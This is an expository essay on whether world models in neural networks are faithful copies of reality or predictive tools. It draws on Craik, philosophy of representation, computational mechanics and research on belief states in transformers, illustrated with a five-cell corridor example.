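# World models in learned systems: predictive tools or faithful copies of reality, and how to test what a model represents

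## What is a world model, and what would make it a copy or a tool?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, a world model is an internal stand-in for part of a system's environment. It may capture the environment's current state or how that state changes. Many researchers think that some trained neural networks contain world models, but they disagree about whether these models are faithful copies of reality or tools that keep only the information needed to predict and make decisions.

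The idea goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that people and animals have in their heads a "small-scale model" of the world and of their own possible actions, which lets them try out alternatives before acting. The organism first translates outside events into internal symbols, then derives other symbols from them, and finally translates the result back into events or into an expectation of them. In this way an engineer can judge whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it.

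Craik's main comparison was with machines. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies into one movement that followed the height of the tide at a chosen place. It looked nothing like the sea, but Craik considered it a model because it shared a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered at the time. He put as much weight on economy, citing the model of the liner Queen Mary that designers tested in a tank because a small boat is cheaper and more convenient than a large one. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, since it is a different thing from its object. Both sides of the later dispute can therefore quote him. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis on his work, takes from him the claims that mental models resemble their targets in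 structure and that their core function is prediction.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote about people's "world models" in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), citing Craik. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025), a program called SHRDLU answered questions about a small world of blocks in the late 1960s, but such hand-built models did not work in realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. The idea survived in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined acting, learning a model from experience, and planning with that model in a single loop.

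*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the phrase prominent. It split a game-playing agent into a network that compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, a network that predicted the next frame's numbers from the current ones and the agent's action, and a controller that chose the actions. The two networks made up the world model and had nearly 4.8 million parameters in total, while the controller had 867. The agent averaged 906 points in a car-racing game that counts as solved at an average of 900. When the controller received only the compressed frame, without the predictor's internal state, the average fell to 632 and the car wobbled on corners.

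The term has since spread well beyond agents of this kind. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts at least six kinds of object now called world models, including video generators and systems that produce synthetic training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

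### A walker in a corridor

A toy case from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) can introduce the vocabulary. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 in order. A walker starts in cell 1 and at each moment steps left, steps right or stays. It cannot step left from cell 1 or right from cell 5. An observer records the moves but not the cells. Vafa and colleagues generated 10 million moves for training, in walks of 100 moves, picking each move at random from those allowed.

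The state of an environment is the set of facts that, once known, make its past irrelevant to predicting its future. Here the state is the cell number. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the walker in cell 2, so the probabilities of what happens next are the same after either walk. A transition model is a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. In this corridor, a step right always adds one to the cell number and a step left always subtracts one. On a slippery floor, a step right from cell 2 might lead to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and leave the walker in cell 2 with probability 0.1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The walker above has a random policy, but a walker trying to reach the far end would do better with "step right until cell 5, then stay".

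Suppose someone trains a neural network on the written record. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns its input, here the moves so far, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives into a new list, which becomes the next layer's input. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. In next-token prediction, the last layer produces a probability for each possible next item, or token, in a sequence. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The tokens here are moves, while in a language model they are words or pieces of words.

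In cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor, the ideal output gives each of the three moves probability 1/3. In cell 1 it gives staying and stepping right probability 1/2 each, and in cell 5 it does the same for staying and stepping left. To get these probabilities right every time, the network has to take account of where the earlier moves have led, although nobody gave it a cell number. The cell number might appear somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a quantity that grows as the walker moves right. When people ask whether a network has a world model, they are asking whether something like this happens.

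Real environments usually provide less information, and a system may have to assign probabilities to several possible states. If the record did not include the walker's starting cell, most short sequences of steps would be consistent with several positions. Four steps right in a row would identify the walker's position, because only a walker that began in cell 1 could take them.

### Knowing where things stand and knowing what would happen

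Researchers use "world model" in two senses. The first is a model of the current state. In the corridor example, this means that something inside the network matches the walker's cell. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adopts this sense and leaves the effects of actions to future work. Vafa and colleagues similarly define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. The second sense, which is the usual one in reinforcement learning, is a model of how the state changes. A system could use it to work out where two steps left would take the walker.

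A system can have a transition model without a record of the current state, or the reverse. A card that reads "right adds one, left subtracts one" is a transition model of the corridor, but it doesn't record where the walker is. A network could correctly update its record of the walker's cell after each move and still be unable to predict where hypothetical moves would lead. This separation also occurs in large systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control, because it does not preserve the hidden state of the scene.

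Disputes often mix the two senses. Li and colleagues describe heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. They observe that, under their own definition, the networks Ha and Schmidhuber named world models do not necessarily contain one. The argument over language models is confused in the same way. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who holds that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. To sort out such claims, she borrows a ranking of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT. The lowest is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows their positions over time but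 not what would happen if the Sun were five percent heavier. A gravitational simulator can show that too.

Mitchell thought that language models might have something like maps and, when they keep track of who is doing what in a story, something like orreries. She knew of little evidence that they have detailed simulators. A good map would fit much of Sutskever's description. Someone who takes "world model" to mean a simulator would not call that map a world model, even if they agreed with Sutskever on the facts.

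### Models that engineers build and models that arise unasked

Ha and Schmidhuber knew where their world model was because they had built it as a separate part and trained it to predict. When engineers train a network only to predict the next token, or only to act well, they don't designate any part as a world model, so researchers have to search its activations for one. The best-known candidate is in a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, whose activations encode the state of the board. Li and colleagues call this kind of model "emergent" if it meets formal criteria that exclude trivial cases.

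What a world model represents may depend on whether engineers built it in or it emerged during training. Engineers who build one in can choose what it has to reproduce. Ha and Schmidhuber trained theirs to compress and predict video frames without any information about the game's score, so it had to use capacity on the track's appearance whether or not that helped with driving. When a world model emerges without being built in, the training task is the only pressure on what it represents. Such a model might keep what the task rewards and drop the rest, but we need evidence that training turns out this way.

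### The mirror view and the tool view

On the mirror view, a world model is good to the extent that it copies the world. The competing tool view is that a model is good to the extent that it helps the system predict and decide.

On the mirror view, a model can be a copy without being complete or looking like the original. Its defenders can adopt Craik's standard, under which a set of pulleys may copy the tide. The tool view still values accuracy, since an accurate model usually helps. The two views disagree about errors that make no difference to the job. Suppose a walker wants to reach cell 5 in as few steps as possible and plans with a transition model whose only fault is that a step left from cell 3 ends in cell 1 instead of cell 2. Stepping left from cell 3 is a bad choice either way, so the walker behaves exactly as it would with a perfect model. The fault counts against the model on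 the mirror view but not on the tool view. If the job changes to predicting how long the walk from cell 5 back to cell 1 takes, the faulty model gives three steps instead of four, and the fault counts against it on both views.

Current work supports the tool view more explicitly than the copy view. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines the value of world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible. Yu and colleagues argue that fidelity has a definite meaning only relative to a declared use, and they accept visual quality as a legitimate standard for a model meant to generate video. Minsky said much the same in 1965, when he called a model good to the extent that its answers agree with the world's on the questions important to its user.

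Fewer people state the mirror view as a doctrine. It is more often a hope about what training will produce. Vafa and colleagues identify such a hope behind foundation models, which are large networks that engineers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The hope is that learning to predict sequences will uncover deeper truths about whatever produced them. Their example is the path from Kepler, who could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns, to Newton, who explained them by laws of force. A network that learned only Kepler's patterns might predict orbits superbly, but on the mirror view it would still have missed gravity, even if nobody ever used it to predict anything else.

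### Accuracy, purpose and subject

Asking whether a world model is a copy or a tool combines three questions: how accurate the model is, what it is for, and what it is about. The answer to one doesn't settle the others, as the map of the London Underground shows. In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, the philosopher Gabriele Contessa calls a representation completely faithful if every conclusion that its standard reading licenses is true. He assumes that the current map meets this standard, although it is nothing like a replica and leaves out the spatial relations among stations. It gives passengers all they need to change trains, but a pedestrian who measures distances on it to choose the shortest walk will go wrong. The map is a poor tool for that purpose, but it is no less accurate, because its standard reading licenses no conclusions about distance.

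A map can also be useful when it is partly wrong. A London Underground map from the 1930s shows no direct line between Euston and Oxford Circus, which the Victoria line now connects. A traveller who knows the map's age can still plan many journeys on today's network with it, as long as she does not treat a missing line as proof that no train runs. The same map is accurate if it is read as a map of the 1930s network, so its accuracy depends on which network it refers to as well as on what is printed on it. The Underground's logo also refers to the network, but nobody can work out a route from it.

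Contessa and Minsky both hold that a model is always a model for some user. A traveller with a paper map decides what the map is about and how to read it. A neural network has no such user inside it, and Mitchell writes that what plays the user's part in a brain or a machine is still poorly understood.

In the corridor example, suppose one number in a network's activations always equals the walker's cell number, and the network's predictions depend on it. That activation is perfectly accurate, and its purpose is clear. But because the walker starts in cell 1, the cell number always equals one plus the number of steps right minus the number of steps left. The activation could therefore represent the walker's position or a running tally of symbols in a text, and we can't determine which from any walk in this corridor.

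## Why do philosophers doubt that a model can be a faithful copy of reality?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) treats it as a common misconception that a representation is a mirror image or copy of its object. It mentions the stories by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the country, which people then abandon. The stories are a weak objection to the mirror view, which doesn't require a complete copy. Four other arguments are more serious because they would count even against a partial copy.

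### Can anyone compare a description with the world?

The American pragmatist Richard Rorty made the most sweeping case in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), arguing against the picture of the mind as a mirror that yields knowledge when its images are accurate. Tartaglia reconstructs his argument step by step in an essay of the same title.

To find out whether a description is an accurate copy of the world, we would have to compare it with the world as it is before anyone describes it. Richard Rorty argues from two premises that we cannot make this comparison. The first, from Wilfrid Sellars, is that a raw sensation can cause a belief, but only something we have already put into concepts can justify one. On this account, John Locke was wrong to suppose that a sensation of red reaches us already understood as red. The second, from W. V. O. Quine, is that we cannot separate statements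 that are true by definition from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. All of them belong to one web of belief, and experience doesn't determine which part to revise. Rorty concludes that we can justify a description only with other descriptions, and that knowledge is "a matter of conversation and of social practice" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*, 2001).

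Rorty judges vocabularies by their usefulness rather than their accuracy. He regards them as tools, and it makes no sense to ask whether a hammer is better than a saw without naming a job. In *Pragmatism* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), he writes that an earthworm or a thermostat contains representations in a weak sense, since something inside it is responsible for its reactions, but that it makes little sense to ask whether those representations are accurate. If he is right, the same presumably applies to the activations of a neural network.

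The best reply accepts that nobody can step outside all descriptions at once, but denies that testing a description requires this. Suppose someone believes that the five-cell corridor has six cells. We can start the walker in cell 1 and move it right until it can go no further. The test relies on other descriptions, such as what counts as a step, but once those are settled, the walker stops after four steps, not the five that six cells would allow, whatever anyone would prefer to say. Rorty could accept this, because counting cells presupposes a vocabulary, and he denied that the world gives us reasons to choose one vocabulary over another. His argument therefore counts against the hope for a single final copy in the world's own terms, but much less against the claim that one description is more accurate than another in terms we have already chosen.

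Tartaglia doubts that Rorty is entitled even to the larger conclusion. If the mirror picture is objectively false, there is at least one objective truth. If it isn't objectively false, it is hard to see how arguments about the errors of Locke and Kant support giving it up. Rorty usually answered that he was making a social proposal. Tartaglia asks whether Rorty would then have defended the opposite theories of meaning if he had thought them better for society.

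The argument also seems weaker when the representation in question isn't our own. A researcher testing whether a network tracks the walker's cell can examine both the activation and the corridor. She can't avoid describing both in her own vocabulary, but she can observe the corridor without relying on the network. The thermostat's owner can likewise check the thermostat against the room. If it is set to 20 degrees and turns the heating off when the room is at 15 degrees, its internal reading is too high.

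### Resemblance and structure are easy to find

A researcher who can examine both the model and reality still has to know what to look for when comparing them. Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance, the obvious candidate, has the wrong logical properties. Resemblance is symmetric, while representation usually runs one way. If a portrait resembles a duke, the duke also resembles the portrait, but he does not represent it. Resemblance also holds between each thing and itself, which is rarely true of representation. Goodman added that any two things are alike in some respect, so if resemblance were enough for representation, everything would represent everything else.

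Hilary Putnam used the example of an ant to argue that resemblance is not enough for representation. The ant crawls over sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. However good the likeness, the line is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and did not intend to draw him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005), Nelson Goodman held that the core of representation is denotation, the relation between a name and the thing it names.

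The philosopher Ronald Giere defended a role for similarity by having the people who use a model specify in which respects, and to what degree, it is supposed to resemble its target. This gives representation a direction and allows for mistakes, because the proposed similarity may not hold. It also means that the users, rather than the similarity, determine what the model is about. The mirror view still keeps part of its claim, because similarity in the specified respects can serve as a standard of accuracy once something else has fixed the subject.

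Many people who think a model can copy reality explain copying by shared structure rather than resemblance, as Craik did with his tide predictor. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that structure is all we can know of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitch, we may infer that their causes can be ordered in some respect, but not in which respect. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge is almost empty. Newman counted two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one-to-one so that things in one stand in a relation exactly when their partners stand in the corresponding relation. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances.

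Three objects are enough to show the difficulty. Call them a, α and β, and suppose that all we claim to know is this: there is some relation under which they have the structure of three cells in a row. In a row, the middle cell is next to both end cells, and the end cells are not next to each other. The three objects form three pairs: a with α, a with β, and α with β. A mutual relation such as "next to" either holds or fails to hold for each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities:

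| Pairs that the relation links | Relations of this kind | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Three isolated objects |
| One | 3 | A couple and a loner |
| Two | 3 | A row |
| Three | 1 | A triangle |

Russell defined a relation as just the class of pairs, or longer groupings, for which it holds. On that definition, each of the eight possible sets of pairs among three objects is a relation, whatever the objects are. Three spoons in different drawers form a row in three ways, one for each choice of middle spoon, and they also form a triangle. So from the claim that some relation arranges the objects in a row, we learn only that there are three of them. Likewise, if a network has three distinguishable activations, some relation among them must match the layout of a three-cell corridor, even before training.

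A defender could reply that only real relations should count, not artificial ones such as a list of pairs. Newman anticipated this and answered with an example of four objects, simplified here to three named a, α and β. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to both α and β but doesn't link α to β, so it arranges the objects in a row with a in the middle. This relation is trivial, but it is more than a list of pairs, so the defender must now count only important relations. Newman thought this was hopeless for things we don't perceive, because we would have to judge which relations are important while knowing only which objects they link. He concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being causally next to something, and so had to give up the claim that we know only structure.

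Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy a theory, which tells us no more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, and the paper finds this knowledge far from trivial. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi propose adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory, so that accidental relations no longer satisfy it. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only by restricting which relations count after all.

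Restricting which relations count is much easier to justify for a neural network than for Russell's hidden causes, because a researcher can specify the relation before examining the network. She might ask whether one activation replaces another whenever the walker steps right, and whether these changes match the order of the cells. Having enough activations doesn't guarantee such a match, so finding one is informative. Some philosophers restrict the relations further, to correspondences that the system uses.

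Even a match that meets a strict standard may not settle what a model is about. The same mathematics describes a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit, and Newton's law of gravity and the law of electrostatic attraction share an inverse-square form. A network whose internal changes matched a pendulum's swing would also match the circuit. The corridor example raised the same problem with position and tally, and adding more structure of the same kind will not solve it.

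### Does success show that a model is true?

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that even if we know what a model is about and it predicts extremely well, we don't need to infer that it is right about how its subject works. On his constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. A scientist who accepts a theory has to believe that it is empirically adequate, but she can remain agnostic about the unobservable things it describes, such as electrons and fields.

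Van Fraassen supports this with theories that are the same in everything observable but differ in the rest. Isaac Newton held that the centre of gravity of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. A rival theory could keep all of Newton's laws but have the centre of gravity move in a straight line at constant speed. Both theories predict the same observable motions, so the success of Newton's mechanics can't be evidence that the centre of gravity is at rest, and people can use the mechanics without having an opinion on whether it is.

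Realists usually answer with the no-miracles argument, named after Putnam's 1975 remark that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. They argue that our best theories predict very accurately, including things nobody had in mind when devising them, and that this would be unsurprising if the theories were at least roughly true but an extraordinary coincidence if they were not. They infer that the theories are probably roughly true. A favourite example is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson worked out that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. He thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

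Van Fraassen gave a Darwinian answer: scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the surviving theories is no more surprising than the fact that surviving mice run from cats. This explains why the surviving theories fit the phenomena used to select them. It doesn't seem to explain why one of them would also correctly predict a phenomenon that played no part in the selection, such as Poisson's spot. Similarly, training a neural network discards weights that predict the training data badly. That explains good predictions on similar data, but good predictions in unfamiliar conditions need a further explanation.

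But Fresnel's theory is also a problem for realists, because it treated light as a vibration in an elastic ether that fills space, and there is no such ether. Larry Laudan listed many successful theories of this sort in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). John Worrall's *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989) offered a compromise. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects and transmits reappear unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although the two men gave very different accounts of what light is. Worrall took this to show that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. Structural realism holds that successful theories get the structure of the unobservable world right, so it can explain their success without assuming that the ether exists.

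Structural realism also faces Newman's objection. A common way to state only what a theory says about structure is to replace each term for something unobservable with "there is something that", which produces what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) uses Newman's reasoning to show that this sentence is true exactly when the theory can be made to fit all the observable facts with the right number of unobservable things. The view would then differ only slightly from van Fraassen's, and the post classes it as a form of anti-realism. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) replies that Newman's argument fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. A structural realist who wants to explain a theory's success probably has to say which relations the theory gets right, as in the three-object case.

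The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman extends the separation of success from truth to everyday perception. In his interface theory, the things we see are like icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps us open a file, although the file in the machine is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman argues that natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, so perceptions that guide behaviour well can displace more accurate ones.

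*Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) uses evolutionary games to test whether natural selection favors accurate perception. Simulated animals compete for territories that contain different amounts of a resource. Animals with the truthful strategy perceive the true amounts. Others perceive only a few categories, which in the interface strategy depend on how much each amount benefits the animal. The more detail an animal perceives, the more is subtracted from its winnings. Each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its average winnings. The interface strategy can drive the truthful one to extinction, especially when more of the resource isn't always better for the animal.

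A simplified version shows why. Suppose the amount of water in a territory ranges from 0 to 100, 50 is ideal, and drought and flood are equally harmful. An animal choosing between territories sees each one as one of two colours. If one colour stands for less than 50 and the other for more, the colours preserve the order of the amounts, but the two kinds of territory are equally good on average, so colour doesn't help the animal choose. If one colour stands for amounts between 25 and 75 and the other for everything else, the animal can choose the first. It then does better than under the first scheme, although the colours no longer show which territory has more water.

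But the second scheme still accurately sorts territories by how close they are to the ideal amount of water, which is a fact about the water and the animal together. The example rules out only a copy that keeps the amounts in their natural order, for an animal that is limited to two colours and has one use for them.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Hoffman and colleagues proved that a strategy tuned only to payoffs beats a truthful one with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of possible percepts grows. The main objections concern how the theorem treats payoffs. It covers all possible payoff functions, including irregular ones on which 40 units of water might be excellent and 41 fatal, while payoffs in nature are probably much smoother. Its truthful strategy also picks the likeliest state of the world and acts as if that state were certain. An animal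 that considered all the possible states and weighed each by its payoff would choose as well as the payoff-tuned one.

A second objection, made by Manolo Martínez in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), is that real animals use the same eyes for many purposes. Water that is too deep to drink from safely may be good for fishing, and an animal's needs change once it has drunk. A two-colour scheme designed for one payoff is useless for the next. Berke and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations in which a fixed perceptual system had to serve changing goals, and truthful perception gained the advantage as the number of goals grew. Hoffman's games show that successful perception need not be truthful, but their results depend heavily on how narrow the animal's task is.

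### Would a perfect copy amount to understanding?

A copy of reality might be accurate and useful but still lack something people want from a model, such as understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model, even one that covers both the current state and how it changes, is not the same as understanding. They use three cases to argue that the idea of a world model is the wrong way to characterise understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

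One example is a computer made of dominoes, from Douglas Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Each domino springs back up some time after it falls, so signals can travel through the network repeatedly. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. The network then tries possible divisors. If it finds one, the dominoes in a "divisor stretch" fall; otherwise, those in a "prime stretch" fall. One domino in the divisor stretch, for instance, never falls. A model that tracks every domino can show that no neighbour knocked it over, and can trace this back step by step. Gupta and Pruthi think this account leaves out the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

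Their second case is mathematical proof. A system could check that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it, but as Henri Poincaré observed, this doesn't require knowing why the lines come in that order. Don Zagier proved in one sentence that every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily verify his proof but find it hard to understand. The third case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that someone who can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits doesn't understand the theory unless they also know the problem it solved, which was why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

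The dominoes are the easiest case to test because we can work out what each kind of model would predict. A domino-by-domino model predicts the correct result for 641 and also for 642, where the divisor stretch falls. If someone glues the first domino of that stretch upright, the rest of the stretch stays standing for 642, even though 642 is even. The domino-by-domino model predicts this correctly, while an explanation that mentions only divisibility wrongly predicts that the stretch will fall. But the detailed model lacks a short reason that covers every input and every other working machine built for the same purpose.

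We could try to put that reason into the model by making "this number has a divisor" one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this and object that if states can be as abstract as we like, we can repair any failure by adding another state, so we can never refute the claim that understanding consists in having a world model. The objection is fair for Bohr's theory, where the missing item is a piece of scientific history, but it seems too strong for the dominoes. For a model to predict which stretch will fall in a working machine, its state needs to include only the input number, the divisor the machine will try next, and whether the machine has already found a divisor. The prediction task determines which facts the state must include, and experiments could show that a particular network does not encode them.

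A network could keep track of all this and still be unable to answer any other question about prime numbers. The case therefore supports the claim that tracking states isn't sufficient for understanding, but not the stronger claim that "no amount of state tracking" can reveal primality. It is also a problem for any simple version of the mirror view. The domino-by-domino model and the divisor model are both accurate, but each leaves out something useful in the other, so we can't call one of them the faithful copy without specifying a level of detail.

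### If almost anything can represent, what is an error?

Some philosophers conclude that we should explain representation by what a model lets its user infer, rather than by a match between model and world. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, defends a version of this view called pragmatic inferentialism. For example, a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table can represent the Lithuanian cities of Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. The pepper mill represents Kaunas in a conversation where people use it to work out where Kaunas lies, and there is no point in asking whether it really represents Kaunas apart from that use. On this view, almost anything can represent anything else if it is adequate for its user's purpose. Accuracy is one kind of adequacy, but too much of it can make a model less useful.

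Nobody stipulates what a brain state stands for, as people at a table can with a pepper mill, so Pesonen explains it through learning. An animal or person acquires models by pursuing goals in some setting, and selects which one to apply using background knowledge, current aims and cues from the setting. The brain keeps a model as long as its predictions are reliable and replaces it when they repeatedly fail. Pesonen draws on research into reinforcement learning, so the account could plausibly extend to artificial agents that learn in a similar way. It is less clear how it would apply to a network that only predicts text and has no goals of its own.

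A theory of representation has to allow for error, because a bad model is still a model. Someone might use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table to stand for Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. If they put the mug between the other two, a listener will infer that Klaipėda lies between Vilnius and Kaunas, when it is actually on the coast, well beyond Kaunas. The arrangement still represents the cities, but it supports a false conclusion about them. Theories that equate representation with an exact structural match can't account for this, because they imply that a wrong arrangement represents nothing.

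Pesonen explains error in mental models through feedback. The brain compares its model's predictions with what it observes, and a mismatch means that the model has produced an incorrect inference. Pesonen states that this process detects clashes between inferences and observations, not directly between the model and reality. This is a reasonable account of how a system detects errors, but it doesn't adequately explain what errors are. A faulty sensor can cause a mismatch when the model is right, and a model can be wrong without a mismatch ever occurring. For example, if the walker's transition model wrongly predicts that one step left from cell 3 leads to cell 1, the walker will never discover the error if it only walks right.

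An inferentialist can say that the walker's model is still wrong, because it licenses the false conclusion that one step left from cell 3 leads to cell 1. This keeps most of the theory. The model's parts still don't have to resemble anything, and its purpose still determines which conclusions matter. But those conclusions must be true of the corridor, whether or not anyone checks them. Pesonen grants that, in practice, a model could hardly support correct and non-trivial inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure.

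## How much of the world can a useful model leave out?

On the tool view, a model can leave out whatever its task doesn't require. Researchers have worked out how much that is for systems that predict and for systems that choose actions.

### Merging histories with the same future

Two histories are interchangeable for a predictor if each possible continuation has the same probability after either one. In the corridor, this is true of any two histories that leave the walker in the same cell. In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the basic ideas of computational mechanics, a theory that sorts all possible histories into groups of interchangeable ones. These groups are called causal states.

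The number of groups depends on how far ahead the observer has to predict. The table gives the probabilities of some continuations when the walker picks at random from the allowed moves.

| Walker's cell | Next move: left, stay, right | Next two moves both left | Next two moves both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
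| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

An observer who only has to predict the next move can merge cells 2, 3 and 4, which leaves three groups. If she has to predict two moves, she must keep all five cells apart. Among the merged cells, "left, left" is impossible only from cell 2, and "right, right" is impossible only from cell 4. Longer corridors require longer sequences to tell all the cells apart. With 101 cells, it takes 50 moves to separate cell 50 from cell 51, since a walker can step left 50 times from cell 51 but not from cell 50.

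Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, state that causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and that no other grouping that predicts as well needs less memory. Any grouping that matches them on both counts is the same grouping with different labels, except for histories with probability zero. A group that contains histories with different futures can only predict a blend of those futures, which is less precise. A grouping that predicts as well as the complete history can therefore only split causal states further, which never saves memory. Measured in bits, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the group, the memory needed over a long walk is about 2.3 for the five cells and about 1.2 for the three groups.

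Their longer paper, *Computational Mechanics*, points out that causal states are optimal for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length. An observer who doesn't need to predict as far ahead can use coarser groups. But she can't keep track of the walker in the corridor using only the three groups. If she knows only that it is in one of the middle cells and then sees it step left, she can't tell whether it is now in cell 1. To keep predicting the next move from a running record, she has to distinguish all five cells.

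In this case the best predictor contains a copy of the walker's position, even though the theory refers only to moves. The predictor leaves out features that don't affect the moves, such as the colour of the walls.

### Uncertainty that is not in the world

The causal states match the cells only because the moves reveal the walker's position. Suppose the observer learns whether the walker moved, but not in which direction. She knows that it starts in cell 1, so after one move it must be in cell 2. After a second move it is in cell 1 or cell 3, with probability 1/2 each. If the walker then stays where it is, her best prediction still changes, because staying has probability 1/2 in cell 1 but only 1/3 in cell 3. The probabilities become 3/5 for cell 1 and 2/5 for cell 3.

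A list of probabilities like this, with one for each state the environment might be in, is called a belief state. Let b(i) be the current probability of state i, and let T(x, j | i) be the probability that the environment, when in state i, produces observation x and moves to state j. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of state j:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(x, j | i) ÷ Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) T(x, k | i)

The second part is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

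If the walker keeps staying, the probabilities of cells 1 and 3 become 9/13 and 4/13, then 27/35 and 8/35, and they keep changing with every further stay. Each belief state gives a different probability of another stay, so the observer can't merge any of these histories. A corridor with five cells therefore produces infinitely many causal states. An ideal predictor lacks the walker's true position because the record doesn't reveal it, but it must track how strongly the evidence favours each cell, which isn't part of the corridor.

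### Belief states in trained networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks contain belief states. They used transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, which can use information from all earlier positions in a sequence. The first training data came from a process with three hidden states that produces strings of the letters A, B and C. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Bayes' rule gives a belief for each possible string, and together these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained the network only to predict the next letter and never gave it the hidden states.

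After training the network, the researchers calculated the correct belief b for each input and recorded a, the 64 activations in the network's last layer. They used linear regression to find the numbers W and c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to b. The resulting points reproduced the fractal. To check that the method wouldn't produce this shape from arbitrary data, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fit also held when they used 20 percent of the inputs to find W and c and tested them on the rest.

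For this process, next-letter predictions have much the same geometry as beliefs, so the fractal doesn't show that the network tracks more than those predictions. The two geometries differ more in a second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between these belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

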